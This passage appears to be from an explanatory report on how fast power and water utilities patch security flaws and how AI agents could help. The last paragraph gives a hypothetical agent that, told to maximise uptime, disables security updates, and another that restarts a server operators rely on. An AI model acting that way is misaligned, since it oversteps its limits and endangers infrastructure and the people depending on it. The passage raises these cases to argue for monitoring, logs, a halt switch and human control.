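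The electricity rules allow for this by letting a company adopt a plan to reduce the risk instead of installing a patch. But a company that used both 35-day periods in full could leave a flaw open for ten weeks. At a 0.5% chance of a break-in each week, the total risk would reach about 5%. NERC set these periods more than a decade ago, and shorter ones for the most serious flaws now seem justified, provided that companies can still isolate systems when a patch needs more testing.

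Agents could help operators catch up on patching. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University quoted by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, thinks AI is still worse at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. But much of the delay comes from finding out which machines need a patch and testing it on each kind, and an agent could do much of that work. Advice on agents for cyber defence, published by the Australian Signals Directorate in July, suggests live monitoring, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to halt the agent (ASD, 2026).

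The goal the operator sets also matters. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a restart. An agent told only to install patches as fast as possible could restart a server while operators were relying on it. It would be safer for the water company to have the agent match new patches to the company's machines, test them on copies and prepare the installation. A person who knows what the pumps are doing that day would then decide when to restart the server.
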